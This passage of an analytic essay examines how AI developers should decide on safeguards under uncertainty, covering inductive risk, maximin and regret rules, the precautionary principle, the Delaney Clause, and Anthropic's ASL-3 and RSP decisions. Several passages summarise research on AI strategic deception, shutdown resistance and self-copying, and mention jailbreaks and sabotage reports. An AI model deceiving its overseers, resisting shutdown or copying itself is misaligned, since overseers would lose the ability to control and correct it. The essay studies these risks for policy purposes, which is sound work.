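Not all philosophers accept Douglas's conclusion. She rejects the ideal of value-free science, which Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, defines as avoiding significant non-epistemic value judgments as far as possible, meaning those that rest on moral, political or other concerns outside the pursuit of knowledge. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, acknowledges that the argument from inductive risk is now widely accepted as a good reason to reject this ideal, but defends Jeffrey's answer using theories of rational belief.

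Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that science can set its standards of evidence without social values. They think using social values would make scientific disputes harder to settle, because people have no agreed way to resolve disagreements about values. This is a reasonable worry about AI evaluations too. If each company's evaluators set their standard of proof by their own view of how harmful a mistake would be, their results would be hard to compare.

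But Uygun Tunç and Tunç also describe a narrower version of the inductive risk argument, which applies mainly when a finding has foreseeable practical consequences and scientists cannot reasonably withhold judgment. Dangerous capability evaluations meet both conditions. A developer runs them to decide what to do with a model, and must either release the model or hold it back while waiting for better evidence. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing that, for practical reasons, they cannot avoid value judgments.

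Evaluators can still avoid some of these judgments by showing how the result depends on them. In the 20-question example, they could report a score of 40% under strict grading and 65% under lenient grading, and leave the choice to whoever decides on safeguards. This takes little work, and developers should do it for any choice that could move a model across a threshold. They could not do it for every choice, since even ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result.

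*Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) defends the argument from inductive risk against a critic who rejected it for risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright hold that formal methods cannot settle every trade-off in scientific inquiry. One such trade-off is how much to qualify a result. An evaluator who says that a model's chance of having a capability is between 0% and 90% is unlikely to be wrong but barely helps the developer. A narrower range is more useful but more likely to be wrong.

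The audience also matters. John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, treats inductive risk as a question about what scientists owe the people they communicate with, and argues that it does not justify using non-epistemic values in public communication. The readers of a system card include regulators, rival companies and biosecurity researchers, who may need different standards of proof. An evaluator advising managers privately can recommend safeguards with one release decision in mind, but in a published report it makes more sense to use a fixed, stated standard of evidence so that readers can make their own adjustments.

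### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

Evaluators usually know most about how strong the evidence is, but this gives them no special authority to decide how much medical research society should restrict to prevent one attack. They should disclose any value judgment they cannot avoid, but they should not have to decide that tradeoff for everyone else.

In practice, companies choose the threshold, although they do not bear all the costs of a mistake. Suppose a false alarm costs a company $20 million. A miss costs society $1 billion in expected harm, but the company expects to lose only $100 million of that through lawsuits and lost business. A miss then costs the company five times as much as a false alarm, but it costs society 50 times as much.

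If the chance of the capability before the test is 10%, the company's own interests lead it to a cut-off of 1.8. It would wait for evidence that pointed towards danger, while society would want safeguards even after some mildly reassuring results. The company could be honest and right about the probabilities and still set its threshold too high. The gap would be smaller if false alarms also harmed the public, for example by delaying a useful medicine.

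This is a good reason for a regulator to set the ratio. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about both. The first two largely determine how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. They are political questions, because the people who would be harmed may not be those who benefit from the model.

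A regulator can also consider fairness, which a calculation of total expected harm leaves out. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could demand more caution about harms to people who had no say in a model's release. It could also consult the public before choosing a limit, as US nuclear regulators have done.

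A regulator may be too cautious, because the public is likely to blame it for a catastrophe it failed to prevent, while few people will notice the research that its restrictions stopped. But a regulator has to answer to elected politicians and the courts, and it can require the same ratio of every company.

The regulator could then set the cost ratio, while evaluators report the strength of the evidence and how it depends on their choices, and companies decide how to provide the safeguards. Someone would still have to estimate, before the test, how likely the model is to have the capability. With a ratio of 50, companies would have to act whenever the probability after the test is above about 2%, but a company could avoid acting by starting from a low enough estimate. The regulator would therefore need to see that estimate or commission its own. Until a regulator sets the ratio, each company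 does so by default, and it should publish the ratio so that the people who bear the risk can object.

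## Decision rules that need no probability figure

A developer that minimises expected loss needs at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is. Decision theorists have also proposed rules for people who know what could happen but not how likely it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls this situation uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where people know the probabilities, and ignorance, where they cannot list all the outcomes. If one of these rules is sound, a developer could use it to justify a precautionary trigger without a risk estimate.

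### One release decision under different rules

Suppose a developer does not know whether its new model has a dangerous capability. It can release the model without safeguards, release it with safeguards, or not release it. The losses below are invented and include harm to the public. Not releasing the model has a loss of 100 whether or not it has the capability, because people go without a useful model.

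| Choice | Cost if danger is absent | Cost if danger is present | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Release with safeguards | 5 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Do not release | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the maximin rule (short for "maximise the minimum"), the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here, that means not releasing the model. To use this rule, the developer only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst.

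Under minimax regret, a choice's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice in hindsight. If the danger is present, the best choice is not to release, so releasing with safeguards has a regret of 50. If the danger is absent, the best choice is to release without safeguards, so holding the model back has a regret of 100. Release with safeguards has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it.

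To minimise expected cost, the developer needs a probability p that the danger is present. The expected costs are then:

- without safeguards: 1,000p
- with safeguards: 5 + 145p
- no release: 100

Safeguards have the lowest expected cost for any p between about 0.6% and 66%. As in the break-even calculation, a rough range for p is enough because the safeguards cost little. If they cost 55 more in both columns, they would have the lowest expected cost only for p between about 7% and 28%.

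A developer that follows maximin makes the same choice as one that thinks the danger is more than 66% likely, even if every expert puts the chance at one in a million. The developer doesn't have to state a probability, but choosing the rule is still a judgment about risk, and the developer has to explain why it should act as if the danger were likely.

Minimax regret is more moderate here, but it has an odd weakness: adding an option that the developer rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the developer could also hold the model back and pay for public defences against the same kind of attack. The loss would be 160 if the danger is absent but only 20 if it is present, because the defences also stop attacks that people plan with other companies' models. The largest regret from releasing with safeguards rises to 130, since the smallest possible loss if the danger is present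 is now 20. The largest regret is 160 for the new option and still 100 for not releasing, so the rule switches to not releasing. This breaks a condition that Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes as perhaps the most central in the theory of choice: an acceptable option should stay acceptable when others are removed.

The two rules can disagree about which choice is the cautious one. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying, and a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Maximin rules out treatment because it could bring both losses. Minimax regret requires treatment, because the regret from losing a lake that treatment would have saved is 7, while the regret from a useless treatment is 5. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary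 rule, but other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

### Choosing under a range of probabilities

Experts who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on a range, and Stewart describes two rules for using one. The first, E-admissibility, keeps every choice that has the best expected value for at least one probability in the range. The second, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), finds the worst expected value of each choice across the range and picks the choice for which this is least bad. For the release decision they give these answers:

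| Range for the danger | Best for some probability in the range | Choice under Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 0.1% to 10% | No safeguards, or safeguards | Safeguards |
| 10% to 90% | Safeguards, or no release | No release |
| 0% to 100% | Any of the three | No release |

Both rules amount to minimising expected loss when the range of probabilities shrinks to a single value, and Γ-maximin becomes ordinary maximin when the range covers every probability. The rules therefore let a developer use whatever it knows about likelihood without claiming to know more.

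Stewart suggests first discarding every choice that is not best under any probability in the range, then using Γ-maximin on the rest. The order can matter. Suppose a developer faces one of two dangers and does not know which. Preparing for the right one leads to no loss, preparing for the wrong one leads to a loss of 100, and splitting the effort leads to a loss of 60 either way. Splitting has the smallest worst-case loss, so Γ-maximin alone favours it if the range covers every probability. But whatever the probabilities are, one of the other two choices has an expected loss of 50 or less, so Stewart's procedure rules splitting out. A cautious developer could reasonably object that avoiding a loss of 100 is worth a slightly higher expected loss. Stewart notes that some people will reject any strict ordering for this kind of reason, and that other philosophers reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe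 first and maximising expected value second.

Someone also has to choose the range. In the third row of the table, lowering the top of the range from 90% to 60% changes the Γ-maximin decision from no release to safeguards. As with the Berkeley recommendations, a single pessimistic expert could decide the outcome.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

Environmental policy also has a rule for acting without firm probabilities, called the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established and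 placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A rule that a developer must add safeguards unless it can rule out a dangerous capability is close to the Wingspread version.

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Releasing a model without safeguards could help an attacker, releasing it with safeguards could do the same if they fail, and withholding it could delay a medicine. A rule against any choice that might cause serious harm would forbid all three. This objection defeats a principle that judges each option on its own, but not rules such as maximin, which compare the options and always select at least one.

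The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by requiring precautions to be proportionate. A precaution must be consistent, so that the standard used to justify it does not also count against it, and efficient, with side effects as small as possible. Suppose a developer's standard is to act on any credible threat to 1,000 lives. The standard justifies filtering a model's outputs if the model poses such a threat and the filters do not. It cannot justify withholding the model if there is an equally credible threat that doing so would delay a vaccine and cause 1,000 deaths. Steel's requirement makes the principle usable, but the developer then has to judge how severe and how credible the harms are on both sides, which is much of what a risk estimate involves.

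In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi criticized the philosopher John Rawls for using maximin in his theory of justice. The rule judges each option only by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Harsanyi pointed out that someone who took it seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them, or fly to another city for a better job, because the plane might crash.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, accepts that maximin is a poor general rule and would use it only under four conditions, which he draws from Rawls: the decision-makers have little or no reliable knowledge of the probabilities; they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees; the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes; and the outcomes they consider are realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner thinks his principle fits everyday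 decisions such as buying insurance. It doesn't fit crossing a street, because people know roughly how dangerous that is and care about getting to the other side.

In the release decision, Gardiner's conditions give good support to adding safeguards, because leaving them off would save only 5 if the danger is absent and lose an extra 850 if it is present. The conditions give much weaker support to holding the model back. Compared with releasing it under safeguards, holding it back would give up 95 if the danger is absent and save 50 if it is present, and most people would care about losing the 95. The conditions would favour holding back only if a failure of the safeguards could lead to an outcome nobody could accept, such as human extinction.

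*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle can capture people's intuitions about caution, and that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better than Gardiner's principle does. The criticism is fair if Gardiner's conditions are meant to define precaution everywhere, but a developer can still use them to decide when ignoring probabilities is defensible.

A more formal objection comes from Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, which claims that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of Peterson's stronger proof:

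- **Precaution:** if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither negligibly unlikely, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other.
- **Trade-offs:** a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes can balance some change in the chance of a fatal one.
- **Dominance:** people should not prefer an option to another that turns out at least as well in every case.
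- **Ordering:** people can rank all their options consistently.

Peterson proves that the four premises contradict each other. For example, suppose one model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, while another has a 2% chance but is much more likely to lead to a cure for a common cancer. If 2% counts as sufficiently more likely than 1%, precaution rules out the second model however valuable the cure is. But anyone who accepts trade-offs will think the cure is worth the extra risk in some such case.

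Boyer-Kassem replies that the proof assumes people can list every possible outcome, but precaution may matter most when they cannot. Few people foresaw, for example, that the chemicals in refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson has misstated the principle, and rejects the trade-off premise because the point of the principle is that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a catastrophe. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson argued that each objection could be answered, and Boyer-Kassem disagreed again in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

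Stewart has since shown that the conflict does not depend on being able to compare all outcomes. A version of the precaution premise contradicts the claim that, in at least one pair of options, the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Defenders of a strict principle must therefore hold that no such pair exists, which is hard to believe. The result is a much weaker objection to precautionary triggers. A developer that releases a model under safeguards has already accepted some extra chance of catastrophe in exchange for the model's benefits, so it does not hold the strict principle. Peterson's version of precaution depends on which option is "more likely" to be fatal, so even a rule without figures can require a comparison of probabilities.

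Caution can also be justified when the probabilities are known. Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Someone who avoids risk gives worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are clear. Suppose everyone agrees that the danger in the release decision is 50% likely. The expected cost is 77.5 for releasing with safeguards and 100 for not releasing, so releasing is better. If the developer gives the bad outcome a weight of 75% instead of 50%, the weighted cost of releasing rises to about 114, and not releasing becomes the better choice. People with different attitudes to risk could therefore disagree about a release even after experts had settled every probability.

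### Which scenarios are plausible enough to count

All of these rules need a list of scenarios, and maximin is especially sensitive to what is on it. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which holding the model back lets a reckless competitor take the lead, resulting in a loss of 500. The other two choices have the same losses as when the danger is absent. The worst loss from not releasing is now 500, so maximin switches to releasing with safeguards, however unlikely the new scenario is.

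Supporters of precaution usually require a threat to meet a minimum standard of plausibility. Many add that the worse the harm, the less evidence is needed to act, but only for threats that have already met that standard. Otherwise, a sufficiently terrible story would justify any precaution without evidence.

The bioethicist David Resnik would judge whether a threat is plausible by scientific argument instead of probability. He counts a threat as plausible if it fits with what scientists know, explains the evidence well or resembles past cases. He accepts that a threat people think almost impossible can still be plausible. This test needs no probability, but it can let in threats too unlikely to justify even a cheap safeguard. In the release decision, safeguards that cost 5 raise the expected cost if the danger is less than about 0.6% likely.

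In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) apply a plausibility standard to the risk that developers become unable to predict or steer an AI system. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to this, including strategic deception, resistance to shutdown and a model's ability to copy itself. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it and applied outside the experiment, and settled differences by majority vote. A study that did badly enough on any of these three criteria counted as speculative, and the rest counted as weak or strong evidence for or against the property.

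Six of the eight properties, including strategic deception, were rated "weakly plausible". Evidence that models can copy themselves was rated "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". These labels are not probabilities. "Weakly plausible" means that there is some evidence for the property but the studies have serious limitations. It does not mean that the danger is unlikely.

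The results depend heavily on how strict the raters are. A strict rater might dismiss a study that tested only one family of models, while a lenient one might accept it if those models were typical of the most advanced. Uuk and colleagues estimate that only strategic deception would remain at least weakly plausible under strict rating. Under lenient rating, all eight properties would, and two would become "highly plausible". If a regulator required precautions against every property that was at least weakly plausible, the rule could therefore cover one property or eight, depending on the raters' strictness. How strict raters should be depends on how bad it would be to miss a real danger, so a plausibility standard still requires the value judgment that Rudner and Douglas found in science.

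Quality of evidence is also a poor substitute for likelihood. Astronomers have excellent evidence that asteroids can hit the Earth, but a catastrophic impact next year is very unlikely. Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may be unable to responsibly produce realistic evidence of the most dangerous AI properties, since the most convincing test of whether a model can escape control would be to let it try. A standard that required strong evidence could therefore exclude some of the worst dangers indefinitely. The assessment also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of how plausible these dangers are for late-2026 models.

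Uuk and colleagues conclude that weak plausibility justifies monitoring and better evaluations, but not dismissal or short-term alarm. This is a sensible use of a plausibility standard, because little is lost by monitoring a danger that turns out not to exist. A developer would need more than weak plausibility to justify withholding a valuable model.

### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause in American food law is a rule that leaves no room for risk estimates. Congress added it in a 1958 amendment on food additives, after hearings led by Representative James Delaney. Under the clause, which Open Casebook quotes, no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had such a finding, it could not approve the additive, however small the dose or the risk to people.

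The law already required additives to be safe, which the FDA took to mean a "reasonable certainty of no harm". Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) points out that this general standard never meant zero risk. The Delaney Clause therefore took away the FDA's discretion over one kind of harm. Like a precautionary trigger, it was attractive because it let officials act on evidence of a danger without calculating how many people it would hurt.

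Better chemistry then extended the rule to traces of carcinogens that nobody would have noticed in 1958. According to Merrill, the smallest amount chemists could detect that year was 50 parts per million, but by the late 1970s they could detect parts per trillion, tens of millions of times less. The Center for Research on Ingredient Safety considers it nearly certain that the lawmakers of 1958 did not have such tiny amounts in mind.

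Congress made one exception that let farmers give animals a cancer-causing drug or feed additive if government-approved tests found no residue in the food. A drug that passed an old test could fail a more sensitive one, even though the meat had not changed.

AI developers face a related problem. A more sensitive food test often detects a smaller dose, which may matter less, whereas a better capability test can show that a model is more dangerous than anyone thought. Developers therefore have good reason to respond to such a result. But a rule that requires full safeguards whenever a test cannot rule out a danger has the same flaw as the Delaney Clause if it treats no danger as too small to matter.

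About 60 years after the clause became law, the FDA withdrew approval for several artificial flavourings that had caused cancer in laboratory rodents at extremely high doses. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* reports that the agency had found no risk to public health in its own quantitative risk assessments but said the clause left it no choice. The law did not let officials use those estimates. Manufacturers can replace a flavouring fairly easily, so a needless ban may do little harm. The same rule would be much harder to defend for a product with large benefits and no substitute.

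For pesticides, the clause had a narrow and rather arbitrary effect. It applied to processed food only when processing concentrated a cancer-causing residue, for example when ketchup contained more of the residue than the raw tomatoes. The campaign group EWG estimates in *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* that the clause covered perhaps 80 of 8,000 uses of pesticides on food.

Congress changed this when it unanimously passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The Act applied one standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", to pesticide residues in both raw and processed food. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, the agency must count exposure from sources such as drinking water, as well as exposure to other pesticides that harm the body in the same way. The agency also had ten years to reassess every existing limit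 on pesticide residues.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that the Delaney Clause still applied to additives other than pesticide residues, although many news reports said Congress had repealed it. For pesticides, the EPA now had to assess people's total exposure and the harm it might cause, but Congress still expressed the limit on acceptable risk in words.

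## Whether triggers avoided the dispute over evidence, 2025–2026

Defenders of precautionary triggers claim that a developer can act on a test result without settling how much it should change anyone's view of real-world risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used triggers in this way since 2025. Both have since faced decisions about more dangerous capabilities and more burdensome safeguards, so their experience is a test of the claim.

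### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. The RSP required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out.

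Anthropic had made much of the decision before it had the results. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to be released under the baseline safeguards, but had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon. After that release, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not it had established that the model needed it. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to improve them through use.

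The tests of Opus 4 then gave Anthropic more reason to go ahead. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the substitute tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and was better at using tools. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found its behaviour more concerning. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not come close to the threshold. The activation report describes these results without giving scores or a cut-off.

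Anthropic added the kinds of safeguards it later used for Opus 5, including rewards for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. The first classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold was broader. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data would slow down anyone trying to copy such large files.

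Anthropic only partly reported what the ASL-3 protections required. It expected the classifiers to add a "moderate" amount of computing and to block some legitimate questions. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected ASL-3 to require. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the burden on its operations as "reasonable". Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, was less sure that making the model so hard to jailbreak had been worth the effort.

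The protections cost so little that Anthropic did not need to know much about the risk. As the break-even calculation showed, a low-cost safeguard against a very large loss is worth having even if the loss is unlikely. Anthropic could therefore add the protections while its staff disagreed about how dangerous Opus 4 was, which is what defenders of triggers say a trigger should make possible.

### How strong ASL-3 had to be

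Deciding that a model needs stronger safeguards doesn't settle how strong they should be. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of people ASL-3 had to protect the model's weights from. The RSP had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that it could stop these insiders, whom the policy defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

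In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reason. The company's main worry about weapons was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was a more likely route to this than theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly change the risk.

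This may be right, but it is a claim about likelihood, and Anthropic gave no figures for it. The argument also relies on the small number of people who could steal the weights, but one employee who stole and published them could give thousands of people an unguarded model. Even a rough estimate of how likely that was would have given critics something specific to dispute.

The change lowered the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it, which made it look worse. Karnofsky later wrote that people at the company had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it included stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. If so, Anthropic may have considered what it could achieve, as well as its analysis of the threat, when setting the standard.

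A similar problem arose at the next level up, because the RSP required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Releasing the model under ASL-3 as a precaution therefore still depended on ruling out the dangers covered by ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests chosen in advance to show that a model was approaching ASL-4.

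Anthropic had dropped that part of the promise in March 2025. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, so it made more sense to review every threshold whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The point about capabilities is sensible, but without tests chosen in advance, the company could decide what counted as ruling out ASL-4 after seeing how the model performed.

### Tests that support neither case

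When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it would keep testing the model and might remove the ASL-3 protections if they proved unnecessary. Nine months later, it still had no clear answer about what its models could do in biology. The models now passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity", because passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high either.

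Anthropic looked for better evidence, partly by supporting a large trial in which people did real laboratory work. Anthropic found these results ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The best public evidence of this kind comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the 153-person trial that Musheno compared with a more alarming study of written protocols. Anthropic did not name the trial it supported, so it may have been a different one. Hong and colleagues received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, and from two philanthropic funders. They also thank staff at Anthropic and five other AI companies for help with design and operations. But the paper is dated 18 February 2026, and six days later Karnofsky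 still described the results of a trial in which Anthropic had invested as forthcoming, though he may have written that before the paper came out.

The participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

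The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result is only weak evidence that AI did not help.

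The group with AI did better on other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

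To see what this does to a safeguard decision, suppose a developer counts a model as dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of completing the core tasks. Let s be the chance of success without AI. Four of the people with AI succeeded and 73 did not, so the likelihood ratio, comparing a model that doubles the chance with one that has no effect, is:

likelihood ratio = 2⁴ × ((1 − 2s)/(1 − s))⁷³

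The ratio is about 0.13 if s is 6% and about 0.31 if s is 5%. With the cut-off of 0.18 from the earlier invented example, a developer who believed s was 6% could leave safeguards off, while one who believed it was 5% should add them. Five successes among 76 people are not enough to determine which figure is right. The calculation also leaves out the results that favoured AI, and including them would raise both ratios.

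People can also disagree about how well the trial represents an attacker. Two-fifths of the group with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Someone with more practice with AI might have benefited more from it. The newest models also arrived too late to affect the result much, with GPT-5 available from the 28th day and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial also supplied a laboratory and materials, which the Frontier Model Forum warns can make the risk look higher than it is.

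A larger trial would narrow the statistical range, but it would take longer, and developers would release more models in the meantime. This tradeoff hardly matters when a company is deciding whether to add a cheap safeguard, but it becomes a serious problem when the company has to decide whether to stop work.

### When crossing a threshold would mean a pause

The next thresholds in Anthropic's old policy required much more expensive safeguards. The company expected to have to protect its model weights against attackers working for states. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable of these attackers was "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of their models crossing these thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without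 pausing development or slowing it drastically.

The cut-off formula shows why ambiguous evidence could justify ASL-3 but not a pause. An ambiguous result has a likelihood ratio near 1. In the invented example, that is above the cut-off of 0.18 for a safeguard whose false alarms do little harm, but below the cut-off of 1.8 for one whose false alarms do ten times as much harm.

A developer could therefore have a good reason to demand stronger evidence before it paused. But if pausing would make it lose its place among the leading developers, it also has a self-interested reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the RSP, described enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Karnofsky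 wanted to change the policy, but he also had reason to avoid embarrassing his employer, which makes his admission more credible.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the new policy. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold places heavy burdens on a company, outsiders may get a misleading picture of the risk.

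The old RSP required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had already promised to do for more capable models.

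This was a good use of precaution. Writing the report was a much smaller burden than a pause, so Anthropic could do it without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, the company replaced its thresholds for automating AI research with a single, much higher one, which required AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic therefore no longer had to decide whether its models could replace an entry-level researcher.

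### The February 2026 rewrite

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. The rewritten RSP moved many of the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic had a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when its competitors could all make strong arguments that their own models were safe.

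Anthropic's main justification was that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company also said it had expected that reaching an important threshold would help it build agreement about risk and persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous, and its own uncertainty had produced a "weak external case".

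Public statements about Opus 4 left the size of the risk unclear. On the day of the release, Obsolete quoted an interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, discussed someone trying to make a virus like COVID and said the company's modelling suggested that this "might be possible". That phrase, like the verbal ratings in Anthropic's later reports, could cover a wide range of probabilities. "Cannot rule out" is no clearer. It explains why a cautious company added a safeguard, but it gives other companies little reason to accept a large burden.

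A probability range would have been more informative, though it might not have been persuasive. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that would be crossed early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world. He expects a long period in which companies can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. A company that stopped work during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm.

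Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. Anthropic can answer that the old policy always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and the 2024 version allowed this whenever any competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out that many people understood the promise to pause as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The criticism is fair even if Anthropic followed the text of its policy, because the promise had helped it win trust.

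Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the rewrite at first but became more positive. They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it admit its limits than retain a promise it would not honour. They also note that Anthropic left its existing ASL-3 protections in place.

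This is a reasonable assessment of one company's options under competitive pressure, but it is less reassuring about triggers in general. The main argument for deciding in advance was that a company would find it harder to change its mind once the cost became clear, yet Anthropic revised its commitment before it reached the most expensive safeguards.

A numerical risk tolerance would also have given Anthropic an incentive to keep its risk estimates low to avoid a pause. Its new Risk Reports reduce this incentive because no rating automatically requires a pause, but for the same reason they limit the company less. If an outside body set the threshold and judged the evidence, the pause could remain automatic without Anthropic having the final say on whether the threshold had been met.

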